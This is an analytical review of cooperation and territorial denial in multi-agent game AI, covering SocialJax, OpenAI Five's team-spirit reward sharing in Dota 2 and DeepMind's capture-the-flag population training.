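*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on three commons maps. One is open, one has rooms that a single agent can defend, and one has rooms with two entrances, which take two agents to defend. The researchers varied how much of each agent's reward depended on the apples other agents collected.

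| Map | Own apples only | Another agent's apple worth 75% of one's own | All apples worth the same to every agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 393 | 420 |
| Rooms with one entrance | 71 | 323 | 338 |
| Rooms with two entrances | 69 | 328 | 342 |

Agents rewarded only for their own apples had low average returns everywhere, and rooms they could have defended hardly helped. They left fewer than two apples on the map, while agents with a fully shared reward left about 18 to 24. This seems to conflict with the 2017 result that selfish agents can hold a territory and keep it productive.

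Differences in training may explain part of the conflict. Guo and colleagues' main training curves come from agents that share one network, so no agent can learn to guard a room before the others do. The apples may also grow back more slowly. Guo and colleagues took their games mainly from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test games. In its first edition, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), an apple with one other nearby has a 0.1% chance of growing back at each step, a tenth of the 2017 figure. Guarding a patch brings less reward when its apples grow back this slowly.

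The high returns with shared reward also do not show that pairs of agents guarded the two-entrance rooms. If every agent gains equally from every apple, no agent has a reason to keep another out. These agents probably did well because they left enough apples to regrow.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) used programs written by language models instead of trained agents. A model wrote one program for all ten players in Gathering, saw the results and revised it three times. When it received only the average reward, it wrote elaborate combat routines, even though all the players ran the same program and its instructions were to raise that average. When it also received figures for efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, it wrote programs that divided the map by distance, and the players did not attack at all. Harvests were almost the same under the two kinds of feedback, at 4.58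 and 4.59 apples per step with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.47 and 3.53 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The programs could see the whole map, and the models had prior knowledge of games and territory, so the result is weak evidence about what agents discover from scratch.

### Which forms of denial needed partners

Selfish learners found the two ways one agent can deny others food or territory on its own, which are removing a rival and guarding an area that is easy to defend. The agent keeps much of the benefit from either, even though removing a rival also leaves more apples for all the others.

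Rooms with two entrances are the clearest case in which an agent needs help, because they differ from single-entrance rooms only in the number of entrances. The two partners need not share a reward, since each benefits from keeping outsiders away from the apples. However, each must trust the other to guard one entrance and not to overharvest. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) makes this harder by pairing the agent with a partner it never met in training. These maps show that defending the room takes two agents, but not that selfish agents will learn to do it.

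Larger groups can control territory in ways that no single agent could. *Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition* (2023) describes a game of workers and cities in which workers stood in diagonal rows to guard their team's territory and restrict the enemy's movement. Units that can move only up, down, left and right cannot pass through a diagonal row. The workers formed these rows more often as training went on, which suggests that they learned to do this. They also built cities in long rows that served as walls.

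| Form of denial | Where it appeared | Did it need a partner? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a rival | Gathering and the commons game | No |
| Guarding an area | Commons game | No, if one agent alone had the beam or the area had a single entrance |
| Guarding a room with two entrances | Melting Pot | Yes, because of the map |
| Blocking movement with a row of workers | Game of workers and cities | Yes, a row takes several workers |
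| Walling in opponents | Food protection game | Unknown, three hiders did it together |

The food protection game is the hardest to classify because its hiders had both partners and a shared reward, and Baker and colleagues varied neither. A run with one hider would test whether the trap needs a team. A run with three hiders, each penalised only for the food taken from its own part of the map, would test whether the trap needs a shared reward, since the hider that fetches the box would then mostly be helping the others.

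## OpenAI Five: sharing reward among five copies of one network

In OpenAI Five, a setting called team spirit controls how much the five agents share their reward. OpenAI raised it during training and compared several values in short tests, so Dota 2 gives some direct evidence of how sharing reward affects a team. The designers of the food protection game never varied how much the hiders shared their reward.

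### The game and the five copies

Dota 2 teams defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases, and each team has towers along the lanes and barracks in its base. Weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march down the lanes in waves. A hero that strikes the killing blow on an enemy creep earns gold, which buys items that make the hero stronger. Dead heroes return after a delay, or at once if the player pays gold for a "buyback". A team sees only what is near its own units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes and ends when one team destroys the ancient, the main building in the other team's base.

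OpenAI Five makes 7.5 decisions a second, or about 20,000 in a game. For each decision, a copy of the network receives about 16,000 numbers describing the visible game and picks from an average of 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero. Only a few of these numbers differ between the five copies, including the distance from the copy's own hero to each unit, a small map of that hero's surroundings and the hero's last action.

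The five copies in the final version of OpenAI Five share some information, although OpenAI (2018) wrote that the heroes' networks had no explicit communication channel. One step compares a quarter of the processed input across the copies and gives each copy the largest value at each position. Each copy's memory stays private. Berner and colleagues added the step so that a copy could use the few observations that only a teammate receives. They did not test whether those observations mattered, and thought the agents might not need them.

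Training ran from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, and the network grew from about 43 million parameters to 159 million. The developers changed the network, its inputs or the game version about twenty times without starting again, using a method they called "surgery". In the simplest case, surgery adds new parts to a network so that it at first behaves exactly as before. Afterwards, they trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final set-up. Rerun took two months and about a fifth as much computing, and it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

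OpenAI Five plays a fifth of its training games against older versions of itself. Each older version i has a score qᵢ, and the training program draws it as an opponent with a probability pᵢ proportional to e to the power qᵢ. If the latest version wins, the program lowers the older version's score by 0.01 / (N × pᵢ), where N is the number of older versions; if it loses, the score stays the same. Dividing by pᵢ corrects for how often the program draws each opponent, so on average a score falls in proportion to how often the latest version beats that opponent. The program therefore keeps drawing older versions that can still win.

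Hand-written scripts, not the network, bought items, improved abilities, chose which items each hero kept ready for use, and steered the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop. In human teams, the poorest heroes usually buy the items that serve everyone, such as wards, which reveal part of the map. The buying script imposed the same division of labor, using the network's prediction of which heroes would finish the game poorest.

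The scripts can also make learned behaviour hard to interpret. Players noticed that the heroes sometimes placed four wards on the same spot. In a Reddit question-and-answer session hosted by nadipity, a member of the OpenAI team, the developers suggested that the heroes may have been placing the wards to free space for better items, since the script bought wards whether or not a hero had a use for them.

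### What the reward paid for

The reward lists some twenty events. These are the ones that matter most for teamwork and denial:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on the tower | Every hero on the team |
| Taking the ancient from full health to none | 5 | Every hero on the team |
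| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero that gains it |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per unit | The hero that gains it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero that kills it |
| Denying a creep | 0.15 | The hero that denies it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that dies |
| Leaving an assigned lane | −0.15 per second | The hero that leaves |

Killing a hero brings a large amount of gold and experience, so the −0.6 reward for the kill reduces the total reward without discouraging kills. The agents receive two-thirds of the reward for a building gradually as it loses health, and the last third when it falls.

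The program multiplies every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes played, because heroes become so strong late in the game that they would otherwise collect most of their reward then. Destroying barracks is nominally worth more than winning, but half an hour into the game its reward has fallen from 6 to about 1.3.

The design therefore included two kinds of denial: denying creeps, and destroying towers and barracks, which weakens the enemy's hold on the map. Subtracting the enemy's average reward adds a third, more general incentive to deny.

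### Team spirit

If ρᵢ is the reward hero i earns by its own actions and ρ̄ is the average of this figure over the five heroes, the hero's final reward is

rᵢ = (1 − t) × ρᵢ + t × ρ̄

where t is team spirit. At t = 0, each hero is paid only for what it does itself. At t = 1, all five receive the same amount. OpenAI raised t from 0.3 to 1.0 over the course of training.

Suppose hero A can take 300 gold or leave it for hero B, who would get 400 from the same opportunity. Counting only the reward for gold, A's choice looks like this:

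- If A takes the gold, it earns 300 × 0.006 = 1.8, and the team average is 0.36. A's final reward is (1 − t) × 1.8 + t × 0.36, or 1.8 − 1.44t.
- If A leaves it, B earns 400 × 0.006 = 2.4, and the team average is 0.48. A's final reward is 0.48t.

A gets more reward by leaving the gold only if 0.48t > 1.8 − 1.44t, which means t > 0.9375. The team gets 100 more gold if B takes it, but A gets more reward by taking it unless the reward is almost completely shared.

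The formula gives a hero's own earnings a weight of 1 − 0.8t and each teammate's a weight of 0.2t. Hero A should therefore leave a reward to teammate B when B would gain at least (1 − 0.8t)/(0.2t) times as much from it as A would.

| Team spirit | Weight on own earnings | Weight on each teammate's | Gold B must get before A does better by leaving 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No amount is enough |
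| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | More than 3,800 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | More than 1,800 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | More than 675 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | More than 300 |

The example leaves out later rewards. A richer B may win fights and bring down towers, and A shares in those rewards at any level of team spirit. If the critic predicts them, leaving the gold to B becomes attractive at lower values of t than the table gives.

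Team spirit also changes how gold compares with buildings. With no sharing, the 2.25 reward for an outer tower equals what a hero gets for collecting 375 gold itself. With full sharing, the hero keeps only a fifth of the reward for its own gold, so the tower is worth as much to it as collecting 1,875 gold. Raising team spirit made helping to take a tower more attractive relative to staying behind to collect gold, although the listed rewards stayed the same.

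Full sharing makes learning noisier, so Berner and colleagues did not start with it. At t = 1, four-fifths of the weight in a hero's reward lies on what its teammates did, so the reward is a poor guide to whether the hero's own last action was good. They tested the effect of sharing only in early training, measuring skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which a random player scores 0, a simple scripted bot about 105 and the version that beat the world champions 254. A difference of 8.3 points means the stronger side wins about 80% of games. Agents with no sharing were the fastest to reach ratings below 125, but agents with t = 0.5 reached 150 and 175 sooner. Berner and colleagues expected full sharing to be best later in training, but they did not run that comparison.

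The results of Rerun suggest that full reward sharing was not essential. Rerun's developers raised team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8 after about two weeks and stopped training before the planned increase to 1.0. Rerun still beat the final OpenAI Five almost every time. That doesn't show that 0.8 is better than 1.0, because Rerun also had the advantage of training in an unchanging set-up.

Incomplete sharing may have caused one failure. The Divine Rapier is a powerful item that drops when its owner dies, so anyone can pick it up. When Rerun's heroes began to use it, the agent's skill fell, and it rose again when OpenAI banned the item. The original agent did not have this problem, possibly because OpenAI introduced the Rapier only after team spirit had reached 1. Berner and colleagues suspected that an item that can suddenly change hands makes the reward more erratic and the critic less reliable.

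The shaped reward did not match winning exactly, as a leftover from an earlier experiment shows. The developers had briefly picked team spirit at random for each game and passed the value to the network through 128 learned numbers. They dropped the experiment but left the numbers in place. Much later, a team member found that setting them all to zero made the agent win about 55% of games against the unaltered version. Training had probably missed this improvement because it raised the chance of winning but left the total shaped reward about the same.

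### Strategies the reward did not name

Most descriptions of how OpenAI Five played come from people who watched it or lost to it, and Berner and colleagues warn that its style is hard to analyse rigorously. Early versions sought large group fights and collected less gold as a result. They could win in under 20 minutes, but if the enemy avoided the early fights, they fell behind and lost slowly. Later versions pressed when ahead and collected resources when behind. They also moved heroes across the map far more often than human teams do, and used up items and slow-recharging abilities sooner.

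OpenAI's 2018 post describes a predecessor from before the main training run that repeatedly gave up its own safe lane, where its heroes can most easily collect gold, to control the enemy's. Professional teams had adopted this strategy only in the preceding few years, and OpenAI used no human games to teach it to the agent. It is a control strategy because it forces the fight onto ground the enemy finds hard to defend, and it also keeps gold from the enemy. The habit seems to have lasted, because in nadipity's session the team said that the 2019 agent overemphasized the enemy's outer safe-lane tower when it played from one of the two corners.

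The clearest example of a strategy learned without a specific reward is creep blocking, which means standing in front of one's own creeps to slow them down so that the two sides meet closer to one's own tower. OpenAI had given its earlier one-against-one bot a special reward for this. A team member later left a two-against-two model training without that reward while he was on holiday, and when he returned it had learned to block creeps anyway.

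For the other strategies, the reward left hints of varying strength:

| Strategy | Named in the reward? | What in the set-up favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Denying creeps | Yes | A reward of 0.15 each |
| Destroying towers and barracks | Yes | Large rewards for every hero |
| Controlling the enemy's safe lane | No | Tower rewards, and the subtraction of the enemy's reward |
| Attacking as a group of five | No | Team rewards for buildings |
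| Concentrating gold on the strongest heroes | No | Full sharing, which makes it unimportant who collects the gold |
| Moving heroes across the map | No | Nothing obvious, and the penalty for leaving a lane discouraged it |
| Early buybacks | No | Spending gold does not cancel the reward for having gained it |

The rewards for buildings only partly explain why the agents attacked as five. When a tower falls, every hero receives the full reward, even one across the map, so a hero does not need to be present to collect it. Joining the attack benefits a hero only if its help makes the tower fall sooner or makes its fall more likely, or if the fight brings other gains. The agents had to learn when joining was worthwhile.

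The evidence is weakest for the concentration of gold. Berner and colleagues say that OpenAI Five came to concentrate resources on its strongest heroes, as human teams do. According to OpenAI's 2018 post, the earlier version instead gave a large share of the gold early on to support heroes, who normally receive it last. Dotabuff's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI* (2019) found gold spread evenly across the heroes even in the games against the world champions, and argues that this let every hero afford early buybacks. Berner and colleagues and Dotabuff could both be right if the later agent spread gold less evenly than the earlier one but more evenly than a human team. Gold counts from many games would be better evidence than impressions.

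William "Blitz" Lee, a professional commentator who played against the 2018 version, said it felt like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy." The developers had trained for at least the selflessness, by raising team spirit in the reward towards 1.

### Five heroes in one lane

At one stage of development, the agents learned to stay together in a single lane and fight anyone who came their way, a collective strategy that nobody had asked for. Berner and colleagues considered it a trap. The group earned more in the short run but missed the gold and experience available in the other two lanes, and a single hero that left would probably have done worse at first.

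OpenAI responded with the penalty for leaving a lane. At the start of each training game, the program assigned every hero to one or more lanes. Until a randomly chosen time, a hero lost 0.15 reward for each second it spent elsewhere, so seven seconds in the wrong lane reduced its reward slightly more than dying did. The penalty applied only during training.

OpenAI later compared training with and without the penalty, found that it had helped little, and concluded that it may not have been necessary. The comparison measured skill, so it does not show whether agents trained without the penalty also grouped in one lane and later stopped. Still, the result makes it less likely that OpenAI Five's later habit of spreading out and regrouping depended on the penalty.

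### Training on wins and losses alone

Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the heroes received a reward only for winning or losing. Team spirit has no effect in this setting because all five heroes always get the same reward. They extended the horizon from three minutes to an hour so that the final result could be credited to decisions made much earlier.

The agents reached a rating of 155, well above the scripted bot, which they beat consistently, but about 100 points below the version that beat the world champions. They also needed far more games than agents trained with the shaped reward. They played the early game poorly but, judging by the games the researchers watched, had learned to coordinate fights late in the game.

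The result was better than that of the capture-the-flag agent trained on wins and losses alone, which learned nothing. Coordinated fighting developed without any reward for kills, gold or towers, so the shaped reward is not needed to explain it. Early-game strategies may depend more on the shaped reward, since players choose lanes in the first minutes, long before the game is won or lost. But the experiment was small, and the agents might have learned the early game too in a longer run.

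### Predicting who will join an attack

When several heroes converge on a tower, they may be following a plan, or each may just be doing the most damage it can in the next few seconds. To investigate, Berner and colleagues added small networks that predict future events from a hero's memory. One predicts whether the hero will soon help destroy each enemy building, giving much less weight to events more than a couple of minutes away. Training this predictor does not change the main network, so the predictor can only use information already in the hero's memory.

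The researchers examined the predictions in the first game against the world champions. For several buildings, all five heroes predicted that they would take part, and they did. In a few cases, the predictions left out one or two heroes, who were busy elsewhere in the recording. In one attack, two heroes' predictions rose as they moved on a tower, then fell to zero when enemy heroes chased them off, although creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later. In another, all five heroes attacked a tower, but just before it fell, most of them turned to pursue enemies who had come to defend it, and their predictions fell too.

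This shows that a hero's memory holds information about what it will do in the near future, beyond its next action, and that this information changes with the situation. It is weaker evidence of a joint plan. Each copy predicts only its own part in an attack, so the test doesn't show whether it also holds information about what its teammates intend. We would expect the five to agree anyway, because they are copies of one network with nearly the same view of the game. The predictions may also be accurate without affecting what the heroes do, just as an onlooker can often tell that five players walking towards a tower will attack it.

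Researchers could test whether the information guides a hero's behaviour by changing the relevant part of that hero's memory and checking whether it still joins the attack. Leaving the other four heroes unaltered would show how much they rely on that hero. Berner and colleagues' evidence consists of examples from a single game, and they give no accuracy figure for the building predictions.

### Matches against professional teams

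OpenAI Five's record against strong players improved sharply in late 2018. In August, it won two of three games against a team of commentators and former professionals, then lost two of three to the professionals of Team Secret. Later that month, it lost both of its exhibition games at The International, the game's world championship. From October onwards, it won all twelve of its listed games against professional teams, ending with a 2–0 victory over OG, the reigning world champions, on 13 April 2019. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) wrongly places the victory over OG at The International 2018.

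People seem to have beaten the earlier version by surviving its early attacks. Its seven wins between June and August 2018 averaged 22 minutes, although five ended in surrender, and its five losses averaged 44 minutes. This fits Berner and colleagues' account of an agent that fought early and could not recover if the enemy survived. By October it had won two games of more than 48 minutes. OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement mainly to eight times as much training.

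According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG chose an unusual line-up to exploit what it saw as the agent's weaknesses against early ambushes and unpredictable play. One player also intercepted the enemy's creeps before they reached the lane. The first game was close until OpenAI Five began to force team fights, which it kept winning, often with heroes that survived with very little health. The second game was over in 21 minutes.

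Several conditions favoured OpenAI Five. Both teams had to choose from 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI had removed items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI had trained with larger pools but could not bring the added heroes up to professional level in time. OpenAI Five had played an enormous number of games with these 17 heroes, while OG normally played with all 117. OpenAI Five also chose its heroes by computing its chance of winning for all 4.9 million possible match-ups in advance. OG's first choice in the first game raised OpenAI Five's estimated chance of winning from 53% to 65%. Two games against the best team in the world are also a small sample.

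### The public games and how people won them

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five. Irpan (2019), writing the day after the OG match, fully expected somebody to find an exploit that the system could not handle. Teams played 7,257 competitive games and OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them, losing 42 games to 29 teams.

The win percentage needs to be corrected for abandoned games. OpenAI Five never abandons a game, but human teams abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games it won, some before play began. Most of these teams were probably losing or expected to lose, but a few left for technical or personal reasons. Excluding the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. This is still very high, though most opponents were not professionals.

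Repeated human wins are better evidence than the overall win rate of whether the agent had a weakness that people could exploit. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came after 459 games and that one team won ten games, almost a quarter of the agent's losses. The other 28 winning teams averaged little more than one win each. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against scripted bots.

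The team with ten wins had evidently found something that worked. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* explains that OpenAI had switched off learning, so every team faced the same fixed agent and could repeat whatever had worked. Neither article describes the winning tactics. In nadipity's session, a viewer who had watched games that humans won thought the agent reacted to what it could see and failed to anticipate ambushes, or heroes who slipped away to attack an undefended lane. A developer replied that the agent's reasoning was hard to compare with a human's and that the agent had learned to counter the strategies it met in training.

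That reply points to a limit of self-play. An agent learns to defend against a strategy only if its opponents, which are copies of itself, use it. In a forum discussion started by the writer gwern, one commenter said that attacking undefended lanes was the usual answer to a team that moves as five, and that the 17 available heroes did not include those best suited to it. If so, the restricted pool protected OpenAI Five from the obvious counter to its most common collective strategy, both in training and in matches against people.

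## Capture the flag: separate agents that learn their own rewards

DeepMind's capture-the-flag project trained thirty separate agents, mixing them as teammates and opponents, and used match results to adjust how much reward each agent got for each game event. In OpenAI Five, by contrast, heroes always played alongside copies of themselves, and OpenAI chose the reward weights by hand. Jaderberg and colleagues released the capture-the-flag work as a preprint in 2018, and *Science* published it in 2019 as *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*.

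### The game and its maps

A player scores by taking the flag from the opponents' base and carrying it to its own team's flag, which must be at its own base. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag it is carrying and returns to its own base after a delay. A dropped flag returns to its base immediately if a player from the team that owns it touches it, but an opponent who touches it first can keep carrying it. The team with more captures wins.

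The map changes from match to match, so an agent cannot win by memorising routes. For indoor matches, the program generates a maze of rooms and corridors and joins it to a rotated copy, so both sides have the same layout. For outdoor matches, it picks one of 1,000 hilly landscapes with rocks and cacti.

Each agent sees only a first-person view, an 84-by-84-pixel image that also shows the status of the flags. At each step it picks one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, tagging and jumping. Agents have no channel for messages and, unlike OpenAI Five's heroes, cannot see what their teammates see.

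### Why partners change

Early in the project, when agents trained in fixed pairs, one agent of a pair could become a freeloader and "just sit in the corner and do nothing," Jaderberg told Lu (2019) in *DeepMind's AI gamer is a better teammate than human players*. Under the default points in Quake III Arena, for example, a player gets 1 point for picking up the flag and 6 for capturing it, while its teammate gets 5 for the capture without having to move. The researchers responded by pairing agents at random.

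Changing partners also makes it possible to tell which agent is at fault. Jaderberg and colleagues rated agents with Elo, the system used for chess players, and assumed that a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings. If B and R are the ratings of the blue and red teams, then

P(blue wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R − B)/400))

If two agents always play together, their results determine only the sum of their ratings, so a strong player and its freeloading partner look the same as two average players. When partners change, a freeloader worsens the results of every team it joins, so its own rating falls.

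The rating formula has no term for how well two particular agents play together, so a high rating is not in itself evidence of teamwork.

### Two levels of learning

At the inner level, each agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise its own internal reward:

J_inner = E[w(ρ₀) + γw(ρ₁) + γ²w(ρ₂) + …]

Here ρₜ is the game event at step t, w(ρₜ) is the reward this agent assigns to that event, and γ is the discount factor. E is the average over maps, teammates, opponents and the random choice of actions.

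The outer level adjusts the reward itself, to maximise the chance of winning:

J_outer = P(the agent's team wins, given w and φ)

φ stands for the agent's learning settings, such as how far each update changes the network. The policy that plays these matches is the one the inner level produces with that w and φ.

| Level | What enters | What leaves | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner | Reward weights, settings and recorded play | An updated network | After every 32 stretches of 100 steps |
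| Outer | Match results, as Elo ratings | For a weaker agent, a stronger agent's network, reward weights and settings, some of them altered | At most once per 1,000 games for each agent |

Both levels are needed because the inner objective gives almost no weight to a win several minutes away, and the outer level compares whole matches, whose results don't show which actions were good.

DeepMind calls the outer procedure population-based training. From time to time, the program compares two agents from the population and uses their ratings to estimate which would win if each were teamed with a copy of itself. If the gap is large enough, the weaker agent becomes a copy of the stronger one, and each inherited reward weight and setting has a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%.

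Jaderberg and colleagues state the threshold as a win probability below 70%, which taken literally would include evenly matched agents. They probably mean that the stronger agent must have at least a 70% chance of winning, which is a gap of about 74 points by the formula above.

The reward weights cover thirteen events:

| Event | Quake's default points | Sign of the agent's starting weight |
|---|---|---|
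| The player captures the flag | 6 | + |
| A teammate captures the flag | 5 | + |
| The player tags an opponent who has the flag | 2 | + |
| The player tags an opponent without the flag | 1 | + |
| The player picks up the flag | 1 | + |
| The player returns its own team's flag | 1 | + |
| A teammate picks up or returns a flag (two events) | 0 | + |
| An opponent tags the player, with or without the flag (two events) | 0 | − |
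| Opponents capture, pick up or return a flag (three events) | 0 | − |

The reward weights start at random values between 0.1 and 10. The weight on picking up the flag was large early in training and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent's capture both doubled. Doubling takes about four successive 20% increases, or copying from agents that started with larger weights.

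### What the parts contributed

The agent's memory has a fast part that updates at every step and a slow part that updates once every 5 to 20 steps, or roughly every 0.3 to 1.3 seconds. The slow part predicts the internal signal that will guide the agent's actions until the slow part next updates. The fast part corrects this signal as new images arrive, and training penalises large departures from the prediction, which encourages consistent sequences of actions. Both parts can also read and write a separate store of past experience. After enough training, the agents mainly recalled the entrances to the two bases.

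Jaderberg and colleagues trained simpler versions of their agent to see what each component added. In their 2019 account for general readers, *Capture the Flag*, the full agent passed the rating of average human players after about 100,000 games and that of strong players after about 180,000. Its final rating was near 1,600, on a scale where a skilled scripted bot has 1,000. An agent trained by self-play on Quake's default points levelled off below the strong players.

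A second test, called fetch, had no opponents. Two copies of an agent had to bring back as many flags as they could on unfamiliar indoor maps, over ten thousand matches.

| Agent | Average flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play with Quake's points | 9 |
| Population with Quake's points | 14 |
| Population with evolved rewards | 23 |
| Population with evolved rewards and two-speed memory (the full agent) | 37 |
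| Full agent trained on fetch itself | 44 |

Each of the first four agents in the table differs from the one above it in a single component, so the table gives a fair idea of what each component added. Jaderberg and colleagues present fetch as a test of cooperation, and they found that only the full agent had learned a coordinated way of moving through the maze. But an agent that finds its way faster also brings back more flags. Running the test with one player would show how much of the gain came from having two players.

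*Perception-Prediction-Reaction Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) kept everything in this method except the memory, which it replaced with its own designs. It evaluated the results by win rates against scripted bots, which give little information about how a team plays.

### Matches with and against people

The tournament had 40 participants, all with experience of first-person games, in five groups of eight. Each played two games against scripted bots and then seven with teammates and opponents picked at random from the other people, the full agents and the agents without two-speed memory. Nobody told the players who was human, and they could not talk to one another. Because each person played few games, the researchers pooled the top 20%, or eight people, as "strong" players.

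Pairs of humans captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than pairs of agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams had a 5% chance of winning. Kotaku Australia misreported this as a mixed team being 5% more likely to win than a pair of agents. PC Gamer's *Quake 3 bots play 450,000 games of Capture the Flag* gives win probabilities of 74% for agents, 52% for strong players and 43% for average players. These figures are probably for games against a mix of opponents, since the evaluation drew its teams from all the types of player.

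Pairs of one human and one agent did better than pairs of humans, according to Lu, and participants rated the agents as more collaborative than other people. But adding a strong player to a team should improve its results even if the two hardly coordinate, and people may like a partner who helps them win. The tournament therefore shows that the agents remain useful when paired with an unfamiliar partner, but not that they adapt to that partner.

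Some of the agents' advantage came from accuracy and reaction speed. They hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for humans, and tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans. When Jaderberg and colleagues cancelled some successful tags to lower the agents' accuracy to 40%, the agents still won about 90% of games against mid-level bots. In a later study, the researchers trained agents that saw the game 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents and intermediate players won 12%, although the agents made about as many tags as people did. Lu's PBS article *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games* describes the delay as part of the tournament, but the margin of 16 flags appears in the 2018 preprint, before the researchers introduced the delay.

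To look for weaknesses, DeepMind had two professional games testers, who could talk freely, play together against a fixed pair of agents. On a single complex map that the agents had never seen, the testers won consistently after six hours. They studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their own runs to avoid them. IEEE Spectrum noted that this result was in a supplementary document, not in the *Science* paper. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%, even after twelve hours of practice. Against the delayed agents, they won 30% of games.

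So the agents had habits that people could exploit when the map stayed the same. It is unclear from the study how much the testers benefited from talking to each other, because they also had time to learn one map and opponents that never changed.

### Three behaviours over the course of training

Jaderberg and colleagues used clustering, rather than relying on watching matches, to identify what the agents were doing. For each agent, they recorded 1,000 matches in which two copies of it played two mid-level bots, and they cut the matches into two-second pieces. Fifty-six yes-or-no features described each step of a piece, such as whether the teammate was in view and which room the agent was in. One neural network compressed each piece into 128 numbers, and a clustering method sorted the pieces into 32 groups, which the researchers then named.

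| Behaviour | When it occurred | What may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting in the opponents' base | From early in training | The large early reward for picking up the flag |
| Following a teammate | Very common midway, then mostly disappeared | DeepMind's explanation is that agents came to cooperate in more complementary ways |
| Defending the home base | Most common towards the end | The doubled penalty for opponents' captures |

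Overall, the agents played most like humans after about 200,000 games, soon after they had passed the strong players' rating. By 450,000 games they played less like humans.

The explanation for the decline in following is plausible, because two players side by side cover less of the map than two who split up. But following would also decline if the agents paid less attention to each other. Counting how often one agent defends while its partner attacks would distinguish between these explanations.

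### Does waiting in the opponents' base take two agents?

A player that waits where the opponents' flag will reappear can take it again at once, without running back across the map. This also gives the opponents less time to score, because a team cannot capture while its own flag is away from home. This control strategy works because of a rule of the game, much as locking ramps worked in hide-and-seek because opponents could not unlock them.

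The rules also make it mostly a two-player strategy. The opponents' flag leaves their base only when a member of the agent's team takes it. After a capture, the player who carried the flag is in its own base at the other end of the map, so only a teammate can be waiting for the flag to return. A lone player could wait only if it had dropped the flag, and it would have to get from its own base back to the opponents' base before an opponent returned the flag.

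This strategy requires a teammate but not a shared plan. The carrier does what it would do alone, and the other agent can see on its screen that the flag is gone. Jaderberg and colleagues tested their agents with one to four players per side, but compared win rates, not behaviours. The argument could be tested by counting how often agents wait in the opponents' base in one-against-one games.

### Coordination between separate networks

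Of the four projects, this one offers the best evidence that separately trained networks can play together. In the other projects' main runs, agents had either no teammates or only copies of themselves. Capture-the-flag agents had to do well with whichever partner they got, and after training they played alongside people who had not taken part in it.

This evidence is weaker because some of the thirty agents share an ancestor, and the researchers list the difficulty of keeping the population diverse as a limitation. The behaviour analysis and the fetch test also paired agents with copies of themselves, so they don't show how agents play with different partners. Of these tests, only the human tournament certainly had unrelated partners.

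According to PBS, Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, objected that the agents do not really collaborate because each responds individually to what it observes, while human players can check in with each other. He is right that the agents have no way to agree on a plan, but they do keep track of their teammates. The researchers found a single artificial neuron that was active only when the teammate held the flag, and they could read many other facts about the game from the agent's memory. As with OpenAI Five's predictions about buildings, this shows that the agent has the information, but not that its choices depend on it.

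### What people designed and what selection found

The designers chose the thirteen events, whether each was good or bad, and winning as the standard for selection, but not how much each event was worth. Changing a weight by 20% cannot turn a reward into a penalty, so every weight in the final agents has the sign the designers gave it.

None of the thirteen events is standing in a particular place or staying near a teammate, so all three behaviours count as emergent, though some are closely related to a rewarded event. For example, an agent with a heavy penalty for opponents' captures has an obvious reason to guard its base. Waiting in the opponents' base is harder to attribute to the reward, because the agents without two-speed memory also evolved their own rewards but never learned to wait there.

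Evolved rewards make it harder to say where a strategy came from. Selection may have raised the penalty for conceding captures because defence wins matches, and the higher penalty may then have taught agents to defend more. Or the higher penalty may have spread because it belonged to an agent with a good network, since copying an agent transfers both its network and its rewards. The behaviour analysis compared the full agent with the agent without two-speed memory, a self-play agent and humans, none of which differs from the full agent only in its reward. Training new agents from the start with the final reward weights held fixed would show whether those weights are enough to produce the behaviours.

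Simulated football gives a clearer example of selection turning agents towards their team. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained 32 agents with the same method in two-against-two matches. The shaped rewards were for individual play, whereas the capture-the-flag designers had included a teammate's successes from the start. Selection gradually gave more weight to the match result, and the agents went from moving at random to chasing the ball and then to playing more cooperatively. The researchers chose which rewards were available, but they did not tell the agents to put the team's result ahead of their own.

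## AlphaStar: one player trained by a league of opponents

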